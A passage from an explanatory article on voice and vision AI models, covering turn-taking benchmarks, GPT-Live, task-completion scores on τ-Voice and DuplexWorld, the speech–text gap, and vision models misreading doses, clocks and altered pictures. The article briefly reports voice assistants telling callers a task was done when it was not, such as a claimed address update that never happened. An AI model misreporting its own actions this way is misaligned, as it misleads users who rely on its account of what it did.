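Their remedy is to keep a numbered record of each request and check it before acting or speaking, so that the system discards answers to old versions of a request. With the same voice and background models, this approach completed 192 of 278 tasks, compared with 29 for another coordination system. The large difference suggests that a strong background model is not enough, and that much depends on keeping the two models synchronized. The experiment did not include GPT‑Live, so it does not show how often ChatGPT makes these mistakes.

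### Measuring how well a model takes turns

The tests that OpenAI used for GPT‑Live include Full-Duplex-Bench, a series by Lin and colleagues that began in 2025. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from FD-Bench, a separate series by a different group. The first version of Full-Duplex-Bench plays audio of a user to the model and records whether the model takes the turn. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) lists the four situations tested and their sample counts.

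| Situation | What the model should do | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| The user pauses before finishing | Keep listening | 353 |
| The user is talking and a backchannel would fit | At most make a brief sound such as "mm-hm" | 55 |
| The user finishes | Take the turn | 119 |
| The user interrupts | Take the turn to respond | 200 |

The four results need to be read together. A model that took every turn would score perfectly in the last two situations and fail the first two, while a silent model would do the reverse. Both would average 50 percent if all four counted equally, although neither could hold a conversation.

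Version 1.5 adds overlapping sound, such as another person talking to the user or background speech while the model is speaking. These conditions are closer to those in the tenant's kitchen. But a recorded user cannot react to what the model says, so version 2 uses one of OpenAI's voice models as an automated conversation partner. *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that this makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what the partner model can do. Version 3 tests whether a model uses tools correctly when people hesitate or correct themselves.

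Full-duplex benchmarks also differ in how they define backchannels, fillers and interruptions, according to *TurnBench* (2026), which compares 14 turn-taking systems. A high score on one benchmark therefore may not carry over to another.

OpenAI reports that GPT‑Live‑1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT‑Realtime‑2.1, its turn-based model for developers, and replied much faster. The combined score does not separate gains from waiting through pauses from gains in handling interruptions. In early tests by the language-learning company Speak, GPT‑Live‑1 interrupted learners almost 80 percent less than earlier turn-based systems. Learners pause often, which makes them a good test of the problem with silence thresholds, but OpenAI chose which customers' results to publish.

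OpenAI also had people hold five- to ten-minute conversations with the new and old ChatGPT voices. They preferred the new GPT‑Live‑1 to the old Advanced voice 75.7 percent of the time, and the smaller new version for free users 69.2 percent of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. The result does not show how much of this preference was due to full duplex, because Advanced ran on a much older model.

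Delegation had a more obvious effect. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT‑Live‑1 answered 75.2 percent of questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting, and Advanced answered 0.7 percent. The stronger model in the background did most of that work. These scores don't show how the gains carry over to everyday tasks or how long the user has to wait for them. OpenAI published no delay figures at launch, and Uberti and Malkani say only that the system can respond in under a second.

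OpenAI's help page says interruptions can still happen despite the improvements, especially with background noise, long pauses or another person's voice. It recommends headphones or a quieter room. Users can ask Live to wait until they want an answer, but a long pause may make it respond anyway. *Instruct-FD* says earlier benchmarks did not directly test this ability to follow instructions about when to speak.

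### Limits at launch and since

In July, OpenAI warned that GPT‑Live might have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some languages. eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained* reports that the model spoke with a heavy American accent and used "bookish" phrasing during a live demonstration of Hindi translation. This was a serious weakness in a product meant to reach people who would rather talk than type. OpenAI said it had optimised the model for some of ChatGPT's most popular languages but did not say which ones.

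OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announce GPT‑Live‑1.1 on 15 October 2026, with more natural accents and new voices for languages including Hindi, Japanese and Korean. *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that the update also recognises speech in different languages more accurately and keeps its voice more consistent when switching between them. Neither gives scores for individual languages, so it is hard to know how much a Hindi speaker would benefit.

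GPT‑Live also launched without access to connected apps, as Thurrott noted, but OpenAI lifted that limit on 23 September. When an action needs approval, the user has to tap the screen, because Live does not accept spoken approval. This is a sensible precaution if other people are talking nearby, but it means some tasks are not hands-free.

GPT‑Live‑1.1, which OpenAI opened to developers on 19 November, still does not take images or video directly. According to 自由時報, a developer who wants an assistant to interpret a picture has to connect it to another model that can.

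Continuous listening also costs money when nobody is speaking. Developers pay five cents a minute for GPT‑Live, not including the background model. At that price, the three hours a day that Plus subscribers may use would cost $9. In November OpenAI added a standby mode for developers. It stops the model after 5 to 60 seconds of silence, cuts the price to two cents a minute, and restarts the model when someone speaks.

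## How well voice assistants complete tasks compared with text

A voice assistant may never interrupt the user and still cancel the wrong order, so several benchmarks from 2026 test voice models on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as exchanging an item in a shop's records. Some of these tasks also have a text version, which lets researchers measure how much worse models do by voice.

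In early 2026, voice assistants were much worse than text assistants at completing tasks. The best voice models have improved a lot since then, mainly because they now reason before they act or pass the work to a model that does. They are still weak on names and codes.

### 278 customer-service calls

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns an existing text benchmark into a series of phone calls. Three of its four authors work at Sierra, which sells AI customer-service systems. Of the 278 tasks, 114 are for an online shop, 114 for a phone company and 50 for an airline.

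In one task, a simulated customer calls a shop to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. GPT‑4.1 writes the customer's lines, and speech software reads them aloud. The voice model that answers has the shop's rules, as well as tools to look up and change the shop's records. After the call, a program compares the records with the correct end state. A model that exchanges the puzzle but doesn't correct the address fails. The score, pass@1, is the share of tasks completed correctly on a single attempt.

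The researchers tested voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI in two conditions. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, sit somewhere quiet and never interrupt. In the realistic condition, callers have varied accents, call from noisy places, cough, interrupt and talk to other people, and bits of sound go missing. Both conditions use telephone-quality sound. GPT‑5, working in text, completed 85 percent of the tasks.

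| Voice model | Clean | Realistic | Realistic score as a share of GPT‑5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 31% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 41% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 45% |

The paper's best-known claim, that voice agents retain only 30 to 45 percent of what text models can do, comes from the last column. The lower figure is 26 divided by 85 (30.6 percent) and the upper is 38 divided by 85 (44.7 percent). With clean sound, the same calculation gives 36 to 60 percent.

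These percentages depend heavily on which text model is used for comparison. GPT‑5 can reason for as long as it needs before each message, while a voice model must answer quickly because a caller is waiting. GPT‑4.1, an ordinary text model that does not reason first, scored 54 percent in text. With clean sound, the best voice model, xAI's, did about as well, retaining 94 percent of GPT‑4.1's score. It retained 70 percent in the realistic condition.

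Reasoning matters a great deal in the phone-company tasks. GPT‑5 completed 90 percent of them and GPT‑4.1 only 34 percent, while xAI's voice model completed 40 percent with noisy callers, more than GPT‑4.1 did in writing. The gap between the two text models was smaller on the shop tasks, where GPT‑5 scored 81 percent and GPT‑4.1 scored 76 percent. OpenAI's voice model scored 71 percent on those tasks with clean sound but 45 percent in the realistic condition. Most of the loss on the shop tasks came from the sound and the way callers behaved.

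### Scores since March

The models in that first comparison date from December 2025 to February 2026. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later account of the benchmark, reports that the best voice score rose from 30 percent for an OpenAI model of August 2025 to 67 percent for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. The Grok score is about 79 percent of the text score. Sierra attributes the latest gain, 29 percentage points in about two months, to xAI adding explicit reasoning.

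*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported in May that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, got only 52.1 percent for the same xAI model when it ran τ-Voice independently. The company makes its own caller voices, which may explain part of the difference. Two runs of the same benchmark differed by 15 points, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences between models.

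The newest results are in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The table below gives some of its scores on τ-Voice and two other tests. One uses spoken reasoning questions, and in the other, people call the models and try to get simple errands done.

| Model | τ-Voice | Spoken reasoning questions | Errands for human callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% | 98.9% | 92.3% |
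| GPT‑Live‑1 with Astra | 74.5% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 98.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 68.6% | 97.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT‑Live‑1 with Sol | 59.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 High | 45.7% | 95.8% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 91.7% | 93.2% |

The τ-Voice scores appear to come from the original version of the test, because the scores for older models match the figures from May. Scores on a revised version, τ-Voice 2.0, are not comparable with scores on the original.

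Phonic 1's score of 79.9 percent is 94 percent of GPT‑5's, so the claim that voice models keep less than half of text performance no longer holds for the best of them. But this calculation still uses Sierra's 85 percent text score, which comes from models such as GPT‑5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The strongest text models of late 2026 might well score higher.

Progress is also uneven. Gemini 3.8 Live scored no higher than OpenAI's voice model of August 2025, while its Extended Thinking version scored more than twice as high. The Gemini Live app uses the Extended Thinking version, so its users may get performance close to the higher score. A developer who chooses the cheaper version for a shop's phone line gets a much weaker assistant.

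### Directions for a pedestrian

Most of τ-Voice resembles call-centre work. Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to ordinary life in *DUPLEXWORLD*. They tested five commercial systems in 3,825 simulated conversations about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, deliveries and navigating a city.

The best system, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49 percent of tasks on the first attempt (pass@1). GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 completed 43 percent, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 40 percent, the small GPT‑Realtime‑2.1‑mini 19 percent and Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic 1 percent. The study did not include GPT‑Live, Grok Voice 3.0 or Phonic 1, so the best voice model at the end of the year could probably do better than 49 percent.

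The researchers ran each scenario five times. For the two leading systems, the chance of succeeding in all of three attempts was about half the chance of succeeding in a single attempt, so a user who gets the right result once can't count on getting it again. Scores also varied by subject. GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 completed 67 percent of the travel tasks but only 20 percent of the banking ones, where the bank may have to refuse requests that seem reasonable.

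In the city task, a simulated pedestrian calls for directions to a particular entrance. The assistant has the map and the pedestrian's position to within about 40 metres, but not the direction the pedestrian is facing. Its route tool gives compass directions, which are useless to the pedestrian, who needs instructions like "turn left".

The systems identified a walker's location with at least 93 percent accuracy, but their accuracy about which way the walker was facing ranged from 22 to 93 percent. If the route goes north and the walker is facing east, the right instruction is to turn left. If the assistant mistakes east for west, it will say to turn right, and the walker will head south. The assistant can check the direction by asking the walker to read a street sign, or by tracking how the walker's position changes over one block.

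The walker moves while the assistant is working out what to say, so an instruction that was right when the assistant planned it can be wrong by the time the walker hears it. In a database task, the assistant can stop and check before acting, because a shop's records mostly stay the same until it edits them. The assistant also can't carry out the final step of the walking task itself. It succeeds only if the walker has taken a reasonably direct route and is at the destination when the call ends.

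| System | Walker arrived | Arrived by a reasonably direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 98% | 49% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 87% | 53% |
| GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 | 40% | 20% |
| GPT‑Realtime‑2.1‑mini | 31% | 9% |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 0% | 0% |

The table covers 45 calls per system with realistic sound. Someone lost in a strange city would probably care more about the first column, where two of the systems did well. Of the 110 calls in which the walker did not arrive, 104 ran out of time after 20 simulated minutes and six ended at the wrong place. Nova scored zero partly because Amazon's service cuts off long sessions.

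### Polite but useless

Gemini and GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 had similar turn-taking scores in the city task (0.54 and 0.56 out of 1), but Gemini got more than twice as many walkers to their destination. Across all six subjects, Gemini had the lowest turn-taking score of the five systems, partly because it paused to use tools. Those pauses make conversation worse, but the assistant may need them to get the facts right.

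Nova 2 Sonic, by contrast, ignored at least 96 percent of the distractions it was supposed to ignore, more than any other system, and its turn-taking was respectable, but it completed almost none of the tasks. A system that does very little will rarely react to a cough or to a remark meant for someone else, so its inactivity raises its score for ignoring distractions. Bhosale and colleagues found that a better warning sign was how often a system did less work than the task required, which had a correlation of −0.85 with success.

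Audio quality did not predict task completion either. GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 and its mini version had similar audio scores, but the full-size model completed 2.3 times as many tasks.

EVA-Bench, an earlier test with 213 business scenarios, gave a similar result. According to Bhosale and colleagues' summary, no system was good at both the task and the conversation. EVA-Bench checks that each simulated caller behaved as intended before scoring the call, so mistakes by the simulated callers are a less likely explanation for the result.

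### Why the same request is harder in speech

The modality gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same task given in speech and in text. Part of the gap comes from the length of the input. A ten-word question takes about four seconds to say, which is 400 sound tokens at Moshi's rate, while the typed question needs perhaps 15. Most of the extra tokens carry information such as the pitch of the voice and the noise of the room, and the model has to pick out the ten words from among them.

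Names are a particular problem because different spellings can sound identical. Typing "Caplan" distinguishes it from "Kaplan", but a caller has to spell the name aloud. Telephone audio makes the spelled letters harder to tell apart. Both benchmarks use a telephone standard that takes 8,000 samples a second, which cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies.

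In Bhosale and colleagues' tests, the systems got about one in six spoken credentials (such as names and account numbers) wrong. GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 had the lowest error rate, at 10.4 percent, while its mini version had an error rate of 20.2 percent. If each detail has a one-in-six chance of going wrong, a caller who has to give two will get both through correctly on the first try only 69 percent of the time. The system can't exchange an item or make any other change to the account until it has identified the caller, so one wrong letter can make the whole task fail.

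Ray and colleagues found this too when two reviewers went through 91 failed calls. The models often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter. But in the 43 failures on tasks that text models could do and most voice models could not do even with clean sound, the reviewers attributed more to faulty logic by the voice model (13) than to transcription (10), and 6 to invented facts or actions. In one call, the model told the customer that it had updated the shipping address when it had not. The simulated caller caused another nine failures, so the benchmark somewhat understates how well voice models perform.

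Models now reason about short spoken questions about as well as written ones. The spoken reasoning test in the earlier table has 1,000 recorded questions, such as how many fruits are in a spoken list that also includes other objects, and several models now answer more than 95 percent correctly. GPT‑Realtime‑2 scores 72 percent on this test with minimal reasoning and 97 percent with high reasoning, but the same increase in reasoning raises its τ-Voice score only from 31 to 40 percent. Models still seem to have difficulty with long tasks, where they have to keep track of several requests, follow rules and use tools while the conversation continues.

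#### Spoken phrasing without any sound

People also word things differently when they talk. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* isolates this effect by using no audio. The researchers had a small model rewrite written questions as people might say them, and separately added typing errors to the originals. Five small open models then answered every version.

Scores on arithmetic and programming problems were 6 to 7 percentage points lower for the speech-like versions than for the mistyped ones. Scores on multiple-choice questions did not differ, perhaps because the model only has to recognise the right answer. If so, casual phrasing should affect a question like "is this mushroom a chanterelle or a false chanterelle?" less than a request to work out a household budget.

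Accuracy depended more on how much of the original wording survived than on filler words such as "um". Adding fillers to a written question lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing them from a spoken-style question did not raise it. Compressing a rambling request into something short and formal, as some dictation tools do, was the most harmful change. It lowered accuracy on one set of school arithmetic problems by 26 points, though part of the loss came from rewrites that changed the question. An app that tidies up what people say may therefore do more harm than one that leaves the filler words in.

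When the researchers let the models reason more, the drop in performance from typing errors almost disappeared, but the drop from casual speech did not. The experiment did not include the largest models, which may cope better. One small model generated the "speech" by imitating how people talk.

#### Instructions that people recorded

For *Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026), nineteen speakers recorded instructions in 11 European languages on their own phones and laptops. The researchers gave two small open models each instruction in both spoken and written form, and kept the material to work on the same. In the text translation task, for example, the passage was always written, and only the request to translate it was sometimes spoken.

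This small change made the translations worse. On a 100-point scale of estimated translation quality, the model Qwen2.5‑Omni fell from 81 to 71 and Microsoft's Phi‑4 Multimodal from 77 to 47. Phi‑4 mostly failed to transcribe a recording when asked aloud, although it did well enough when asked in writing. Informal requests generally produced worse results than formal ones, whether spoken or written.

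When the output was speech, however, Qwen did about as well with spoken instructions as with written ones. (Phi‑4 cannot produce speech.) The gap therefore depends on the kind of output the user wants. Both models are much smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Gemini Live, so the sizes of these drops are weak evidence of how those products perform.

### Noise, accents and languages

Ray and colleagues also added the parts of the realistic condition one at a time, using the shop tasks.

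| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise and missing sound | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions, coughs and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Noise caused the smallest average drop, 4 percentage points. Accents caused an average drop of 10 points, but the drop differed greatly between companies. xAI's model lost 18 points and Google's lost one. A caller with a strong accent might therefore get much better service by switching assistants, but wouldn't learn this from either app.

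In the table, xAI's model did better with accents, noise and interruptions together than with accents alone, which is hard to explain except by chance. With 114 tasks, a score near 40 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

The accents are also artificial, produced by speech software from written descriptions. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* includes a set of these descriptions adapted from Sierra's. One is of a man from Dhaka with a strong Bengali accent, but it also includes slow, distracted speech that sounds far away, so if a model does badly with this voice, the accent may not be the reason. Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative rather than definitive. Bhosale and colleagues, who also used synthetic voices, found that some of their systems could not detect certain voices under some settings.

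Tests with real speech support the general concern. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports that real accents, emotion, noise and conversation cause recognition failures that established tests with clean speech miss. Another benchmark, μ-Bench, which Sierra released in April, contains 4,270 utterances from real customer calls in five locales, according to Barres, a co-author of τ-Voice. It covers only transcription, so it can show that a system got a name wrong but not whether the system then asked again and corrected the mistake.

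There is much less evidence for languages other than English. τ-Voice and DuplexWorld are both entirely in English, so they don't measure how often a Hindi or Gujarati speaker would complete a task. The closest figures are from Züfle and colleagues, who found that Qwen followed spoken instructions noticeably less well than written ones when translating in Czech, Dutch and Swedish. They attribute this to the model rather than the recordings, because a separate recogniser could transcribe the recordings reasonably well. But that recogniser got 26 percent of the words wrong in Dutch, twice its average, so the recordings may partly explain the Dutch result.

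These are all European languages with a lot of written material online. The gap is probably wider for languages with less, but that is an extrapolation.

### What a stronger model in the background repairs

GPT‑Live's two entries in the leaderboard table show what delegating reasoning adds, because they pair the same voice model with different background models. GPT‑Live completed 59.3 percent of the τ-Voice tasks with OpenAI's Sol at low reasoning effort and 74.5 percent with Astra at medium effort. GPT‑Realtime‑2.1, which does its own reasoning, completed 45.7 percent even at its high setting. Each GPT‑Live score comes from a single run, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

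So delegation makes up for much of the loss from weak reasoning and careless tool use, which is consistent with the science and web-search scores in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

Handing work to another model helps much less when the task is easy. With human callers and simple errands, GPT‑Live‑1 succeeded 87 to 91 percent of the time, and GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 succeeded 91.5 percent of the time without such help. GPT‑Live‑1 was also slightly worse on the short spoken reasoning questions, possibly because the voice model answered some that it should have handed over. In τ-Voice 2.0, Artificial Analysis gives the voice model extra instructions to hand over reasoning and tool use, and an app without those instructions might hand over less.

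A stronger text model also can't recover a sound it never received. It may detect that a customer's name matches no record and have the voice model ask for the spelling again, which helps. But if the voice model mishears one boiler fault code as another that also exists, the text model has no sign of the error. OpenAI offers developers a partial remedy called keyword biasing, which makes the voice model more likely to recognise words on a list supplied in advance. A clinic could list its doctors' names, but a general assistant has no list of everything a user might say.

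The handover can lose information. The experiments on phrasing suggest that shortening a spoken request is risky, so a voice model that passes on a brief summary could cause similar problems. OpenAI's sample code avoids this by sending the conversation's context with the question.

### Human callers and ordinary errands

The simulated callers in these benchmarks are in some ways easier to deal with than real people. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are more patient and have perfect memories. A real customer might hang up after spelling an email address for the third time, so in this respect the benchmarks probably make voice models look better than they are.

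Other features of the tests make voice assistants look worse than they would in household use. A phone app can send fuller sound than a telephone line, which should help with names and codes. Few household requests involve an airline's fare rules or a bank's duty to refuse, and a person asking for help with dinner can usually accept a partly right answer. Still, some of the failures would carry over. Ray, in *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, attributes 94.8 percent of failures to weaknesses in general conversational skills that any service would need, and the rest to gaps in knowledge of the particular business.

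*Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which paid participants call two anonymous systems with the same assignment and choose the one they prefer. Some assignments only involve a question, such as when a swimming pool opens on Sunday. Fifteen require the system to do something, such as order two pizzas and a side dish for less than $45, including delivery. For these, Artificial Analysis also checks whether the system took the correct final action.

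At the launch in August, the best system succeeded in 94.7 percent of these calls. With the same voice and reasoning, GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 completed twice the share of errands that it did in τ-Voice. τ-Voice therefore understates how well voice assistants handle simple everyday jobs in English. The arena's scores somewhat overstate performance, because they exclude calls in which the participant strayed from the assignment, as people do in ordinary life.

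Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* also includes cascades, which τ-Voice did not test. A cascade from ElevenLabs succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, close to the best speech-to-speech models, while those from Deepgram and Inworld succeeded 74 and 70 percent of the time. The older design can therefore do this kind of work well, but success depends heavily on the product.

Participants' favourite at launch was the minimal-reasoning version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which replied in just under a second but succeeded in only 74.6 percent of the errands. The newer Gemini 3.8 Live is nearly as popular and succeeds 93 percent of the time. But callers can't easily tell during the call whether a request has succeeded. Artificial Analysis found that some conversations sounded as though the system had completed the request when its final action had failed. A caller told that their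 dental appointment is booked, for example, has little reason to check and may discover the failure only on arriving at the dentist.

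## How models read photographs and how well they do on everyday ones

Voice models often get names and codes wrong, even when the caller spells them out. A tenant with a boiler fault can avoid this by photographing the code on the display, if the model reads the photo correctly. Models now describe ordinary pictures well, but they are much less reliable on the details people tend to ask about, such as a dose, the time on a dial or whether a part is missing.

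### From pixels to tokens

A digital photo is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Models turn this grid into tokens in different ways, but a common method works like this for a photo of 1,008 by 1,008 pixels.

The software cuts the photo into square patches, 14 pixels on a side. That makes 72 patches across and 72 down, or 5,184 in all. Each patch contains 588 numbers, three for each of its 196 pixels.

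A separate model called the vision encoder converts each patch into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that summarises what the patch shows. The encoder also uses the patch's position and surroundings, so the vector for a plain white patch can reflect that the patch is part of a kettle.

The system then merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, which leaves 36 rows of 36, or 1,296 vectors. It also makes each vector the same length as those the language model uses for words. Merging reduces computation, though 1,296 tokens is still about as many as a thousand words of English would take. Finally, the program puts these image tokens in the prompt alongside the question.

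*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) calls this arrangement "late fusion", because the encoder finishes processing the picture before the model uses the question. The encoder produces the same vectors whether the user asks for the colour of a medicine box or its expiry date. If it drops a small detail, the language model cannot go back to the picture for it.

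### Small print on a medicine box

Shrinking the photo can lose details even earlier. By the method above, a phone picture of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels would take 15,552 tokens at full size. Shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, it takes 972, which is a good reason to shrink it.

The table shows what this does to a dose printed in digits 1.5 millimetres high on a box 12 centimetres wide.

| How much of the photo's width the box fills | Digit height in the original | Digit height after shrinking |
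|---|---|---|
| All of it | 50 pixels | 13 pixels |
| Half | 25 pixels | 6 pixels |
| A quarter | 13 pixels | 3 pixels |

Digits 13 pixels high are readable, but at three pixels a 3, a 6 and an 8 are much the same grey smudge. In the last row, the phone recorded the dose legibly, but the assistant discarded that detail. A larger or more capable language model would not recover it, although it might supply a plausible number.

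The user can avoid this by moving the phone closer. An assistant that keeps the original photo can also crop the part with the dose and encode it again at full size, but it has to recognise the need to do so.

### Where wrong answers come from

Blur is one of several reasons a model might get a dose wrong from a photo. Suppose a box contains paracetamol tablets of 1,000 milligrams each, twice the usual strength. The model might misread the number because the photo is poor, which is a failure to see. It might read the whole label correctly but miscalculate how many more tablets the user can safely take today, which is a failure of reasoning. Or it might recognise a paracetamol box and answer "500 milligrams" because that is the usual strength, even though the digits are clear.

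All of these errors give the user a wrong number, but they have different remedies. A closer photo helps when the model can't make out the details, and more reasoning helps when it gets the arithmetic wrong. Neither reliably stops a model from answering based on what similar photos usually show, and the user gets no hint that this has happened.

### Overlapping circles and eye charts

In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tried to test models' sight with as little reasoning as possible. They showed four leading models, including GPT‑4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seven kinds of simple drawing. They assumed that people would score 100 percent.

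| Task | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 87% | 94% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 79% | 88% |
| Count nested squares | 75% | 92% |
| Count the crossings of two lines | 57% | 75% |
| Count the routes between two stations on a simple map | 49% | 58% |
| Count a grid's rows and columns | 47% | 74% |
| Count overlapping circles | 39% | 66% |
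| Count overlapping pentagons | 31% | 78% |

The models averaged 58 percent, compared with 24 percent for random guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 78 percent. Two early reasoning models did no better than the ordinary ones. "Blind" was too strong a word, since some models reached nearly 100 percent when the researchers put more space between the shapes. The models had trouble with crowded detail, and in small open models Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that the encoder had often preserved the detail that the model then got wrong in its answer.

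These four models are long out of date. The closest comparison for newer ones is an eye test described in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026). People gave consumer assistants charts of 61 symbols and asked which way each symbol faced.

| Assistant | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
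| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

The symbols on an eye chart are separate, so reading them should be easier than tasks with overlapping circles. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues left eye charts out of their test partly because GPT‑4o already did very well on them. Two years later, some assistants still misread a large share of the symbols, and Grok's score depended mainly on whether the user had turned on thinking mode.

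The wording of the instructions mattered as much. Through the developer interface, Claude got 98.6 percent of the symbols right with a full set of instructions and 50.1 percent with a shorter set. These average about 74 percent, close to Claude's scores in the app, which combine both sets of instructions. Claude can therefore read the chart almost perfectly, but it may misread half of it for a user who gives shorter instructions.

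*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected harder cases by asking students on an AI course for questions that seemed easy to people but defeated the best chatbots of October 2025. By the following summer, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67 percent of the questions with pictures correctly and GPT‑5.5 answered 59 percent. Both scored above 80 percent on the text questions. No model scored above 60 percent on counting objects in a picture.

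The students picked these questions because models failed them, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in general. They do show that many of the failures seen in late 2025 had disappeared by mid-2026. There were only about 43 picture questions, too few to show that Gemini is really better than GPT.

### Clocks and gauges

Analogue clocks are hard to read because the model has to tell the two hands apart, measure their angles and keep the hour consistent with the minutes. On a dial 200 pixels across, the tip of an 80-pixel minute hand moves about 8 pixels a minute, so it can stay inside the same 28-pixel token for three minutes. The token's vector can still record the hand's exact position, but only if the encoder has learned during training to preserve it.

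Scores on ClockBench, a clock-reading benchmark, have risen quickly. The top score in the first round was 13.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By the time of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model read 50.1 percent of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.1 percent for people. The clocks must be fairly hard to read, since people get about one in ten wrong. GPT‑4o scored 54.8 percent on an earlier Chinese test that included clocks and gauges, so a kitchen clock with plain numerals is probably easier for models to read than ClockBench scores suggest.

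Some models also seem to answer without measuring anything. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that many of them tended to answer "10:10" whatever the clock showed. Advertisers often set clocks to that time because it looks attractive, so it is probably very common in training pictures. On other instruments, the models' answers clustered at multiples of ten, and reasoning for longer did not stop this. GPT‑5 also read one electrical meter as 26 amps when the pointer was at 20.

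Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, found that GPT‑4.1 had made progress in reading clocks. They then tested it on different kinds of clock to see whether it had learned to tell the time or only to recognise familiar pictures, and found that its ability to generalise was limited. A boiler's pressure gauge poses the same problem, because each manufacturer draws the scale differently and the owner needs to know whether the needle is at 0.8 bar or 1.2.

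### Answering from expectation

The cleanest way to tell whether a model is answering from expectation is to change one thing in a familiar picture. If a model answers that an ordinary dog has four legs, it may have counted them or just recognised a dog. If the dog in the picture has five legs, an answer of four suggests that the model didn't count them.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on normal and altered pictures of animals, logos, flags and board games. The models made no mistakes on the normal pictures but scored 17 percent on the altered ones, where three quarters of their answers fit the normal version. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent, so some of the pictures were hard for people too.

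*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier and tested newer models. It introduced 554 pairs of realistic pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the numbers are small, so difficulty with counting itself should not matter much. A third test, in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), covers counting and several other subjects.

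| Test | Models | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Five leading models of 2025 | 100% | 17% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting only | GPT‑5 | 93% | 15% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models, mostly open | 92% | 50% |

People scored 97.5 percent on the altered pictures in CounterCount, although each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people, which should be more accurate than one person's answer. When the models made mistakes on those pictures, they gave the usual number for that animal or object 77 percent of the time. If the models had merely counted badly, their wrong answers would have been more scattered.

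The models did worst when something was missing, which matters more for everyday photographs than errors on a rabbit with four ears. They gave the usual number in about two thirds of cases where the researchers had removed a part, and in roughly a quarter to a third of cases where the researchers had added one. Someone who has assembled a chair, for example, might send a photo to check that all the screws are in. A chair with a missing screw looks very much like a finished chair, so a model that answers from expectation will say that it is finished.

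Simple remedies helped only a little. Telling the models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they could see raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted had the same effect. Turning on reasoning raised accuracy by 3.8 points in the four models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with it. They ran the main test with reasoning off, and the two commercial models they tested, GPT‑5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, are not their makers' strongest. The best models may well score above 50 percent with reasoning on.

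The effect also depends on the subject. The models in CounterCount got 78 percent of the altered food pictures right but 20 percent of the altered insect pictures. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT‑5 was more accurate on altered industrial pictures (85 percent) than on the originals (73 percent). On medical images, its accuracy fell from 61 percent on the originals to 32 percent on the altered versions.

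### Ordinary scenes and the newest models

The tests above mostly use models that their makers have since replaced. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested autumn 2026 models on things adults work out at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. These are the scores on the 288 questions about still images.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 94.1% |
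| GPT‑6 Astra | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.3% |
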